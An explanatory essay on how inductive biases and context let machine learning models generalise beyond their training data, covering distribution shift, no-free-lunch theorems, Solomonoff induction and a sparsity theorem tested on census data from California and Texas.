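# How inductive biases and context help machines generalise beyond their training data

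## Generalisation, distribution shift, inductive bias and context

Machine learning programs work out rules from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that somebody wrote. In the most common form, supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or "dog", or a scan with a diagnosis. The learner (the training procedure together with the model it adjusts) returns a rule that maps inputs to labels. The examples already have labels, so the rule is useful mainly for new cases. Generalisation is how well the rule does on those new cases.

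### Training data, test data and one shared distribution

To measure generalisation, researchers split their examples into training data and test data. They fit a rule to the training data, then count its mistakes on the test data, which they did not use for fitting. A loss function scores each prediction; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The standard way to fit a rule is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the available rule with the lowest average loss on the pooled training examples.

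Training data often come from several environments. An environment is one set of conditions under which data are collected, such as one hospital, one city or one writer. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) describes ERM as pooling the data from all environments and looking for the rule that does best on the pool as a whole. The drawback is that ERM ignores which environment each example came from, such as which hospital produced a scan.

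The classical explanation for why a low loss on past examples predicts a low loss on future ones assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and that future cases come from the same distribution. A rule that would often err on future cases would then probably have erred on at least one training example too. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the best-known theorem of this type, from 1989. Let d be the capacity of the set of rules, meaning the size of the largest collection of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Given a number of examples proportional to (d/ε) × log(1/(δε)), the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in the set that fits all the examples will err on at most a share ε of new cases.

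The theorem covers only new cases from the training distribution. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that no guarantee holds in general for cases from other distributions.

### When the distribution changes

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases a model is used on. For example, a shift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a company takes its driving software to a city with more snow. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting correctly on cases from a distribution other than the training distribution.

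Aaronson and colleagues give a small example of how generalisation can go wrong. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. One rule that fits these photos is "cat", which answers according to the animal. Another is "cat XOR pixel colour" (XOR means "exclusive or"), which gives the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow.

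| Animal | Top-left pixel | Answer of "cat" | Answer of "cat XOR pixel colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red (training) | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red (training) | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow (new) | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow (new) | Dog | Cat |

Both rules are perfect on the training photos, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other. Both also satisfy the 1989 theorem, since each would stay perfect on any number of new red-pixel photos. Nobody seriously expects a working image classifier to fail in this way, but the classical theory cannot explain why it doesn't.

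A piece of bookkeeping helps here. Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the loss of a rule f on the new distribution as

loss of f on Q = loss of f on P + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of changing distributions. The equation is true by definition, because Δ(f) is just the difference between the two losses. Its use is to separate what ordinary theory controls from what it leaves open. Suppose that every photo in Q has a yellow pixel. "Cat" then has a loss of 0 on P and a shift term of 0. "Cat XOR pixel colour" also has a loss of 0 on P, but its shift term is 1, the largest possible: it gets every photo wrong.

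Data from P alone cannot bound the shift term, however much we collect. Yellow-pixel photos have probability zero under P, so ten million training photos are no more informative about them than one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) point out more generally in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, which someone has to assume or check.

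Checking helps less than one might hope. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, P, will do well on another, Q. As Zhao states their bound, the error on Q is at most the error on P, plus a measure of how far the two sets of inputs differ, plus the combined error, on P and Q together, of the best single rule for both. The measure of difference is large when two available rules disagree much more often on one distribution than on the other. "Cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" never disagree on red-pixel photos and always disagree on yellow ones, so the measure takes its maximum value. The bound is still correct, but it is useless in this case because it allows an error rate of 100 per cent.

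Distribution shifts differ in what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, as in the yellow pixel example if "cat" is the true rule. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change (more dogs, say), but cats and dogs still look the same. Under concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. Zhao warns that these names are diagnoses that can be wrong, since it is easy to call something a covariate shift without asking whether the labelling rule stayed the same.

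Suppose that 90 per cent of the cat photos have a red pixel and 90 per cent of the dog photos have a yellow one, because one photographer took most of the cat photos and another, with a different camera, took most of the dog photos. The pixel is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not in other environments. A model trained by ERM may well rely on it, since a single pixel is easier to detect than the shape of an animal. If instead every cat photo has a red pixel and every dog photo has a yellow one, the data are confounded. The pixel's colour and the animal's shape then always occur together, so either could explain the label, and the photos provide no evidence for one over the other.

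### Inductive bias

Since the photos do not determine which rule to use, the learner needs some other basis for choosing. Tom Mitchell called this a bias in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, and defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. The usual term today is inductive bias. Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias cannot classify cases it has not seen.

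Mitchell also listed where a reasonable bias might come from, and each entry has something to say about the pixel.

- Factual knowledge of the domain: the corner of a photograph does not turn a cat into a dog.
- The intended use of the rule: if missing a cat is much worse than a false alarm, a rule that says "cat" more readily is the better choice.
- Knowledge about the source of the training data: the red pixel may be a known fault of one camera.
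- A preference for simple and general rules, which favours the rule that leaves the pixel out.
- Analogy with rules learned earlier: if shape was enough to tell horses from cows, it is probably enough here.

Biases also differ in strength. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* distinguishes absolute from relative biases. An absolute bias rules out some hypotheses entirely, as when a programmer crops the corner off every photo so that no rule can depend on it. A relative bias only ranks hypotheses. Their own example is the decision tree, a classifier made of a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The standard algorithms try small trees first and move to larger ones only if no small one fits. A preference for rules that use few features is also relative, and would lead the learner to choose "cat" in the pixel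 case. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem on when that preference carries over to a new distribution.

A prior is an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner assigns to rules before it sees the data. Suppose a learner gives "cat" a prior probability of 0.99 and "cat XOR pixel colour" 0.01. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the rule gives to the observed labels, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Both rules give the observed labels probability 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 whether the learner has seen ten photos or ten million. When the learner then sees a cat with a yellow pixel, it answers "cat" with 99 per cent confidence, which comes entirely from the prior.

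The word "bias" can cause confusion because in public debate it usually means unfair treatment of people, as in racial or gender bias. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, suggest that the different uses all refer to a departure from some standard of equal treatment. Social bias is unequal treatment of groups of people, while inductive bias is unequal treatment of hypotheses. Any inference beyond the data requires inductive bias, but whether the result is fair to anyone is a separate question.

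Statistical bias is the error in an algorithm's average prediction across many training samples of the same size. It equals the average prediction minus the true value. Dietterich and Kong give the example of straight lines fitted to a sine wave, which miss every bump regardless of the sample. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average.

An inductive bias can cause statistical bias, though it need not. In one of Dietterich and Kong's tests, a decision-tree program made 2,834 errors on average, of which 1,788 were systematic and 1,046 came from variance. They then strengthened the program's preference for small trees by requiring at least 25 training examples at the end of every branch. Errors from variance fell to 195, but systematic errors rose to 4,281 and the total to 4,476. Systematic errors rose because small trees were a poor match for that problem, whose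 boundaries all ran at a slant to the splits the trees could make.

### Neural networks, transformers and two ways to adapt them

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, in small steps that reduce the loss. The network's inductive biases come from its layout, its starting weights and the way training changes those weights. No one specifies these biases explicitly, so researchers mostly have to find them by experiment.

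A transformer is a neural network for sequences. Most large language models are transformers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). An operation called attention lets the computation at each position use information from other positions, with weights that depend on their content. A transformer language model trains on one task, predicting the next token from those before it.

Models trained on that task can develop in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt with no change to their weights. Gupta and colleagues give the sequence "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-", which a good model completes with "Madrid". The two finished pairs are enough to identify the task, even though the prompt doesn't name it. Zhao describes the prompt as a tiny dataset from the new distribution, with the drawback that misleading or unrepresentative examples can lead the model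 to rely on the wrong cue.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's weights, so its effects last, unlike what a model learns from a prompt, which is lost once the prompt is removed.

### Context

Context is information supplied alongside an example, other than the example's own input or label. Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, uses an older and narrower definition, in which a feature is contextual if it is uninformative about the label on its own but helps in combination with other features. For example, a speaker's accent does not reveal which vowel the speaker is pronouncing, but it changes how a listener should interpret the sound. Turney gives hair colour as an example of a feature that doesn't help alone or in combination. In Turney's worked example, a main feature on its own puts the probability of the positive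 class at 0.44, so the best guess is "negative". Adding a contextual feature, which alone leaves the probability at exactly 0.5, raises the probability to 0.53 and changes the best guess to "positive".

Context in the broader sense comes in four main kinds:

- **Unlabelled cases from the same environment.** A folder of other photos from the new camera, all with a yellow corner, suggests that the colour belongs to the camera and not to the animal.
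- **Explanations and instructions.** A note may tell the learner to ignore the corner pixel. Gupta and colleagues have a model write a poem on gravitational fields, first for a teenager and then for a physics graduate: the request is the same, and the right answer differs.
- **Facts in the prompt.** "This camera prints a yellow dot on every picture" states something about the world and leaves the learner to work out what follows.
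- **Source tags.** A label on each training example records which website, hospital or camera it came from, which is the information that ERM throws away.

Information is a bias if it is built into the learner and context if it is supplied with the input. A programmer who crops the corner from every photo builds in a bias, while a user who types "ignore the corner" supplies context. A learner must already be able to use context, so context never fully replaces bias.

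### Sparse, noisy, contradictory and observational data

Training data can leave a question open for different reasons. One is sparsity, which means there are few examples relative to the number of rules that could still fit them, as when a clinic has twelve scans of a rare tumour. People often manage with so few examples, and Ilievski and colleagues attribute this to strong common-sense assumptions from evolution and experience.

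Noisy data contain random errors, which follow no rule the learner could predict. For example, an annotator might hit the wrong key on one photo in fifty. An annotator who believes that all small dogs are cats makes consistent errors instead, because these errors all follow the same false rule.

Contradictory data contains conflicting answers to the same question. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) constructed such data from 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a majority vote cannot identify the correct solution. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in another, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type.

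Observational data are records of a system on which nobody intervened. For example, a log of barometer readings and storms shows that the needle falls before a storm, but not whether pushing the needle down by hand would bring rain. Interventional data record what happened after someone set a variable to a chosen value. *Toward out-of-distribution generalization through inductive biases* (2022) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which places acting on the world one rung above observing it, and argues that inductive biases help an agent move from the lower rung to the higher one.

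The red-pixel photos can be plentiful, correctly labelled and free of contradiction, and still fit both rules equally well. An intervention would distinguish them. If a researcher repainted the corner of one cat photo yellow and the correct label was still "cat", that photo alone would rule out "cat XOR pixel colour". The learner need not do the repainting itself. Passive learning is learning from records one did not produce, and such records may contain other people's interventions. For example, a language model trained on scientific articles learns from the results of many experiments it did not run.

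## Why no learner can do without prior assumptions

Mitchell's claim that a learner without bias cannot classify unseen cases has a short proof. It belongs to a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. In their best-known form, these theorems state that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The underlying problem goes back to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Past success can't justify it, because relying on past success already assumes the resemblance.

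### The counting argument

The argument has four premises:

1. There are finitely many inputs and labels, and any assignment of labels to inputs could be the true rule.
2. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and has nothing else to go on.
3. Only its answers on the remaining inputs count.
4. All rules that fit the observations carry equal weight.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that, without prior assumptions, no method of processing the observations beats a blind guess on average when predicting unseen inputs. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m of the inputs with their labels. A rule that fits these observations can give any of the k labels to each of the n − m unseen inputs, so k^(n−m) rules fit. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m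 − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules give it that label. This number is the same for every label, so any prediction for that input is correct under 1/k of the fitting rules, the same share as for a blind guess.

More data reduces the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules still split evenly among the k possible labels for any unseen input. Testing on held-out examples doesn't help either. If a statistician draws fitting rules at random until one passes a held-out test, that rule is still no better than chance on any input outside the training and held-out sets.

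Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This holds even for a perverse method that predicts good oatmeal because the last two bowls were bad.

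### An example with the numbers 0 to 18

Ebtekar and colleagues use the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and labels. The learner is given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct under about 15 quintillion of them.

Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But a cubic fits as well:

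f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so the cubic agrees with f(x) = x there. The arithmetic is modulo 19, so results wrap round after 18, as hours do on a clock. At x = 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so the cubic predicts f(0) = 9.

Choosing from a small set of rules does not settle the matter, even though a small set is less likely to contain a rule that fits by luck. There are only 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but the cubic also belongs to a set of 361 rules, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

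| Set of rules | Size | Rules that fit the three observations | Prediction for f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19^19 | 19^16 | Every value from 0 to 18, equally often |
| Polynomials of degree three or less | 130,321 | 19 | Every value from 0 to 18, once each |
| Straight lines, ax + b | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + ax + b | 361 | 1 | 9 |

The two small sets are the same size, and each contains exactly one rule that fits, although the last set looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from a cubic that they had fitted to the data. A learner restricted to straight lines does well if the true function is f(x) = x and badly if it is the cubic, while the reverse is true of a learner restricted to the other set. A low degree is not a safe guide in general either. For example, rounding a number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials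 fit it very badly.

The example also shows why the no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict the 1989 theorem on learning from a single distribution. That theorem assumes the true rule lies in a set of limited capacity. The set of all yes-or-no rules on n inputs has capacity n, so the theorem guarantees little for it until the learner has seen about as many examples as there are inputs. A useful guarantee requires a smaller set, and choosing that set is an inductive bias.

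### Why weigh all rules equally?

Critics have mostly attacked the premise that all rules carry equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report an early objection that this premise amounts to assuming the label of every unseen input is a coin flip, whatever the learner has observed. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all methods perform equally well.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies ever having proposed that all problems are equally probable in the real world, and treats equal weights as a mathematical tool. In Wolpert's analysis, a method's expected performance depends on how it behaves on each problem and how probable each problem is. The more closely these two lists of numbers align, the better the method performs. Knowing that real problems are not all equally probable does not show which method suits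 them. Wolpert also proves, for search algorithms, that if one method beats another under some distributions over problems, it loses correspondingly under the others.

Wolpert compares two scientists who choose from the same list of learning methods. One picks the method that does best on held-out data (cross-validation), and the other picks the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible target functions, their choices do equally well on unseen inputs. Yet no working scientist would use the second procedure. Wolpert infers that scientists share a strong assumption about the world, which nobody has yet written down formally.

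Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighing all distributions equally merely moves the disputed premise up a level, where it needs defending just as much. They seem to be right, but the case for bias doesn't depend on equal weighting. They also state a weaker result that makes no assumption about how probable different problems are: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly while some other learner does well. The counting argument guarantees a true rule on which the given learner does no better than chance. A rival that outputs that rule whatever the data will make no mistakes on it. The rival is useless on other problems, but its success shows that this one was solvable and that the original learner's bias was wrong for it.

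### Real problems have patterns

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorems but argue that they matter little in practice. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs a given string of data. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. At most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter. Weighting all strings equally therefore puts almost all the weight on data without any pattern.

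Random labels can almost never be compressed, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of two image collections and of most of the tables they tried. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They arranged tables on subjects such as airline delays as pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, gave higher probability to repetitive sequences.

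This is good evidence that the bias of neural networks suits many real problems, but it does not show that they can generalise without one. Compressibility also does not determine what happens after a distribution shift, because "cat XOR pixel colour" takes only slightly longer to describe than "cat", and both compress the labels of the red-pixel photos extremely well.

### Grue: simple in which language?

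A deeper difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this in 1946 with an invented word, "grue". In the version Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that, while "bleen" means blue until that date and green after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions for 2031.

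The natural response is that "green" is simpler, because the definition of "grue" needs a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen after that", and to them "green" would seem contrived. Aaronson and colleagues note that the same goes for the photos: one could set up a classifier's parameters so that "cat XOR pixel colour" is the natural rule and "cat" the complicated one. (Their own answer is to count the features a rule depends on, which favours "green" because "grue" depends on the time as well.)

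The Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends on the programming language used to measure it. Defenders of the measure point out that any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, this constant matters less per symbol as the data grow, but for any particular string, choosing suitable languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. With only three observations, the choice of language can therefore determine what the learner predicts.

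Ebtekar and colleagues go further and observe that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. If each rule of probability p is given a code about log₂(1/p) bits long, the most probable rules have the shortest codes and so count as the simplest. The advice to prefer the simplest rule therefore doesn't favour any particular rule until someone fixes the language used to describe them.

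### Can a learner get its first bias from experience?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to the common defence that a bias, such as a preference for simple rules, will probably work again because it has worked before. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems and, after each one, finds out the complete true function. The series is itself a learning problem, where each input is a position in the series and its label is a whole function. However many problems the learner has already solved, each of the k^n possible functions is the answer to the next problem in an equal share of the remaining possibilities.

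A toy model of evolution illustrates why no learner can do without prior assumptions. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 survives these three days, and all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day the number is 0, and one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, the same rate as on the first day, because three days of selection have done nothing to prepare the population for a new number.

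The outcome changes if some functions are more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this was the case in real evolution, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions like f(x) = x more common than most. Selection can then build on this initial bias.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the same regress in choosing statistical methods, where any procedure for deciding whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less troubled by this. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that every inference needs some assumption, but that no single assumption has to support them all. For example, a hospital might test its assumption that two scanners give comparable images by relying on other assumptions about its patients.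 They concede that the chain of justification still has no end, but it resembles ordinary research, in which people question particular assumptions one at a time. A learner must still start with some bias, but if that bias is suitable, the learner can go on to learn useful priors from earlier tasks.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting bias intended for every problem. The observations form a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next symbol. His method takes every possible computer program whose output begins with the observed string and gives a program L bits long the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The predicted probability of a 1 is the total weight of the programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all these programs, including any that print nothing more. After 01010101, the short program "repeat 01"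 outweighs any one program that prints the same eight symbols and then departs from the pattern, because the departure takes extra bits to specify.

The method has a strong guarantee on its total loss. The loss at each step is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. If a rival predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every string at least w times the probability the rival gives it, so its total loss exceeds the rival's by at most log₂(1/w). For a rival with a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits over the whole sequence, even if the sequence runs to billions of symbols and an adversary chose it. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), therefore recommend Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard".

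No computer can carry it out, however, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Sterkenburg uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that any predictor a computer can run must fail on some sequence that a computer can generate. Each symbol in this sequence is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that contains a copy of the predictor could forecast the sequence perfectly.

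Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee holds because every program has some weight in the mixture, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. Treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal to approximate does not help engineers much either, because every workable approximation loses the guarantee and, with a suitable choice of programming language, any computable method counts as an approximation. Sven Neth adds in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Advocates can either rely on approximations and give up universal convergence, or keep an ideal that cannot be computed.

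### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity is available. They propose measuring how accessible a rule is from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has at hand. For example, a learner with nothing else at hand needs the whole text of *Hamlet* spelled out. A learner with decompression software can use a shorter compressed file, one with internet access needs only a download command, and one who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Formally, they propose running Solomonoff induction on a computer that can look up all this background information, so a rule counts as simple if a short program can produce it using that background.

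This breaks the tie between the two functions on the numbers 0 to 18. For us, it is easy to write a program that chooses f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. A program that chooses the cubic must include the numbers 4, 8 and 11, and nobody would know to include them before seeing all three observations.

The main theorem bounds the method's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of a rival predictor:

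regret ≤ (information about the data in the rival's code that the vantage point lacks) + a constant

A rival that wins by 1,000 bits must therefore contain roughly 1,000 bits of information about the data it is predicting. A companion theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such information on its own, even using random numbers.

The bound only compares the method with its alternatives. Ebtekar and colleagues say their method may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Goodman's point still stands, since a speaker of the grue language has a different vantage point and the theorem holds equally well from there. The method is also still uncomputable, so Sterkenburg's objection to approximations applies to it too. Its main contribution is to tie bias to information, so that an engineer can improve such a learner by giving it access to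 more of what she knows, without deciding in advance which rules it should prefer.

### How much bias, and from where

The counting argument proves that a learner needs some bias, but it does not show which bias is right or that a person must design it.

In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), Boopathy, Liu and colleagues propose a way to measure how much bias a task needs. They take the share of the rules fitting the training data that also generalise well, and define the required bias as minus the logarithm of that share. In the 0-to-18 example, one function out of 19^16 is exactly right, so a learner needs about 68 bits of bias to find it, or a little over 4 bits to get f(0) alone. For real tasks, they estimate that classifying the varied photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, needs more bias than recognising handwritten digits, and that learning new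 categories of simple images from a few examples each needs more still.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take their bias as an input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a set of rules to choose from as well as data. It returns f(x) = x when given the straight lines and the cubic when given the other set of 361 rules. In both cases it finds the best rule in the set, which is all one can expect of it. This leaves open who or what supplies the set.

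Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer can often choose a suitable model itself. Suppose it tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. With more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. This guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so it doesn't apply if, for example, a yellow pixel has been added to every new photo.

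## When a preference for simple rules survives a change of distribution

Aaronson and colleagues looked for a condition under which a preference for simple rules protects a learner from changes like the yellow pixel. Their theorem extends the 1989 result to new distributions, using the same count of features that favours "green" over "grue".

### The sparsity theorem

Each input is a list of n features, x1 to xn, which might be pixels, blood tests or answers on a form. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let d be the capacity of the rules the learner would consider if it already knew which k features to use. The true rule f is k-sparse, and the learned rule h can be any k-sparse rule under consideration that fits every training example. The theorem asks for a number of examples proportional to

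(d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every such h then errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This holds for the training distribution and for any other distribution in which the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution, meaning that each combination of their values is as common as it was in training. The other features can change in any way.

The proof has two steps:

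1. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, and each choice gives a set of rules with capacity at most d. Aaronson and colleagues prove that M such sets together have capacity at most 4d + 10 ln M, so the k-sparse rules as a whole have capacity at most 4d + 10k ln n. The 1989 theorem then bounds the error on the training distribution.
2. Whether f and h disagree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, disagreements are equally common before and after the shift, so the error rate does not change.

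The distributions must agree on the features the learned rule uses, as well as on those in the true rule. Suppose the true rule is x1, and x2 is 0 in every training example but always 1 in use. Like "cat XOR pixel colour", the rule "x1 XOR x2" then fits the training data perfectly and is always wrong in use, even though the distribution of x1 hasn't changed. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the learned rule uses x2, whose distribution has changed. The rule "x1" would stay correct however x2 changed, so two rules that fit the same data can be safe under different shifts. Sparsity limits the risk because at most 2k features have to keep their distribution.

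Sparsity can't help with confounded data, though. If x2 equals x1 in every training example, the rules "x1" and "x2" are equally sparse and fit equally well. The theorem gives no guarantee once the two features differ, because their joint distribution has changed. Sparsity also doesn't help if the right rule is not sparse in the features supplied. Recognising a cat takes thousands of pixels, whereas checking that the top-left pixel is red takes one.

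### What it costs to search a million features

Not knowing which features matter adds the term k log n, which grows very slowly with the number of features, n. With k = 3 and a million features, the term is about 41 (using natural logarithms), even though there are about 167 quadrillion ways to choose three features from a million.

Three yes-or-no features allow 256 possible rules, and there are about 167 quadrillion ways to choose three features from a million, so there are at most about 4 × 10^19 rules to consider. A rule that errs on more than 1 per cent of cases has a probability below 0.99^m of fitting m random examples. After about 5,000 examples, the chance that even one of these bad rules still fits is less than 1 per cent. A learner that knew the right three features in advance would need about 1,000 examples, so having to find them adds about 4,000. Going from a million features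 to a billion adds only another 2,100 or so.

These figures cover only data, not computing time. Checking every set of three features would take a very long time, and Aaronson and colleagues leave finding efficient algorithms as an open problem.

### Partial agreement, imperfect labels and rotated features

Two real distributions rarely agree exactly, even on a few features. A second version of the theorem therefore allows partial agreement, measured by a number r between 0 and 1. Any set of values of the relevant features that has probability at least ε in use must have at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of slightly more than 1/r, so r = 1/2 roughly doubles it. If some common combination of these features never occurred in training, r is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds.

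Labels can also be wrong, in which case no rule may fit the data perfectly. For this case Aaronson and colleagues bound the error on the new distribution by

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any k-sparse rule can achieve, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for any single k-sparse rule. The relevant features are now those used by the learned rule and by the rule that achieves λ. Suppose that 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random in both distributions, and that r = 1. Then opt is 0.05 and λ is 0.10, so the bound is 15 per cent plus ε, three times the error of the true rule. The data requirement is also higher, because it now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

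Another weakness of counting features is that the count depends on how the data is recorded. If a database stores x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 instead of x1 and x2, a rule that used one feature now needs two. The first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs in much the same way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also consider rules that depend on k weighted sums of the features, whatever the weights. The two distributions must then agree along the directions that the true and learned rules use.

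In this version, the capacity bound for rules built from a fixed number of polynomial conditions grows with k × n instead of k log n. With k = 3 and a million features, k × n is 3 million, while k log n is about 41. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, since even simple linear classifiers have capacity n. The original theorem's much smaller bound thus depends on having the right features to begin with.

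### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on 2024 census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 80 per cent of 81,451 records from California, kept the rest for validation, and then tested on 58,797 records from Texas. Each record had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features researchers normally use for this task. They used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty lets the model use more columns.

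| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. Between 102 and 702 columns, accuracy in California hardly changes, so it is almost no help in predicting that accuracy in Texas drops by more than nine points. The drop begins at about the point where the model starts to use columns whose distributions differ more between the two states.

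The experiment is consistent with the theorem but does not test it directly. The theorem concerns joint distributions, but Aaronson and colleagues compared the states one column at a time, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. Sparsity may not fully explain the result. Accuracy in Texas falls by 5.6 points between 672 and 702 columns, a large change for 30 extra columns. The penalty also keeps weights small, so larger weights probably account for part of the drop.

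### Why the older bounds say so little

Unlike the sparsity theorem, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues uses a measure of difference between distributions that an engineer can estimate from unlabelled data. She marks the training inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The better this classifier does, the further apart the distributions are.

But the classifier may succeed because of a difference that has nothing to do with the task, such as the pixel colour that made the bound vacuous (it ruled nothing out) for the cat and dog photos. The sparsity theorem avoids this problem because it depends only on the features that two particular rules use. However, nobody can fully check its condition, which involves the features of the unknown true rule. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues has a similar limitation, because nobody can calculate its λ term without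 labels from the new distribution.

Estimating the difference from a finite sample adds another term to their bound:

4 × √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With a capacity d of 1,000, 100,000 inputs from each side and 95 per cent confidence, this term alone is about 2, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Large neural networks have far higher capacities than 1,000.

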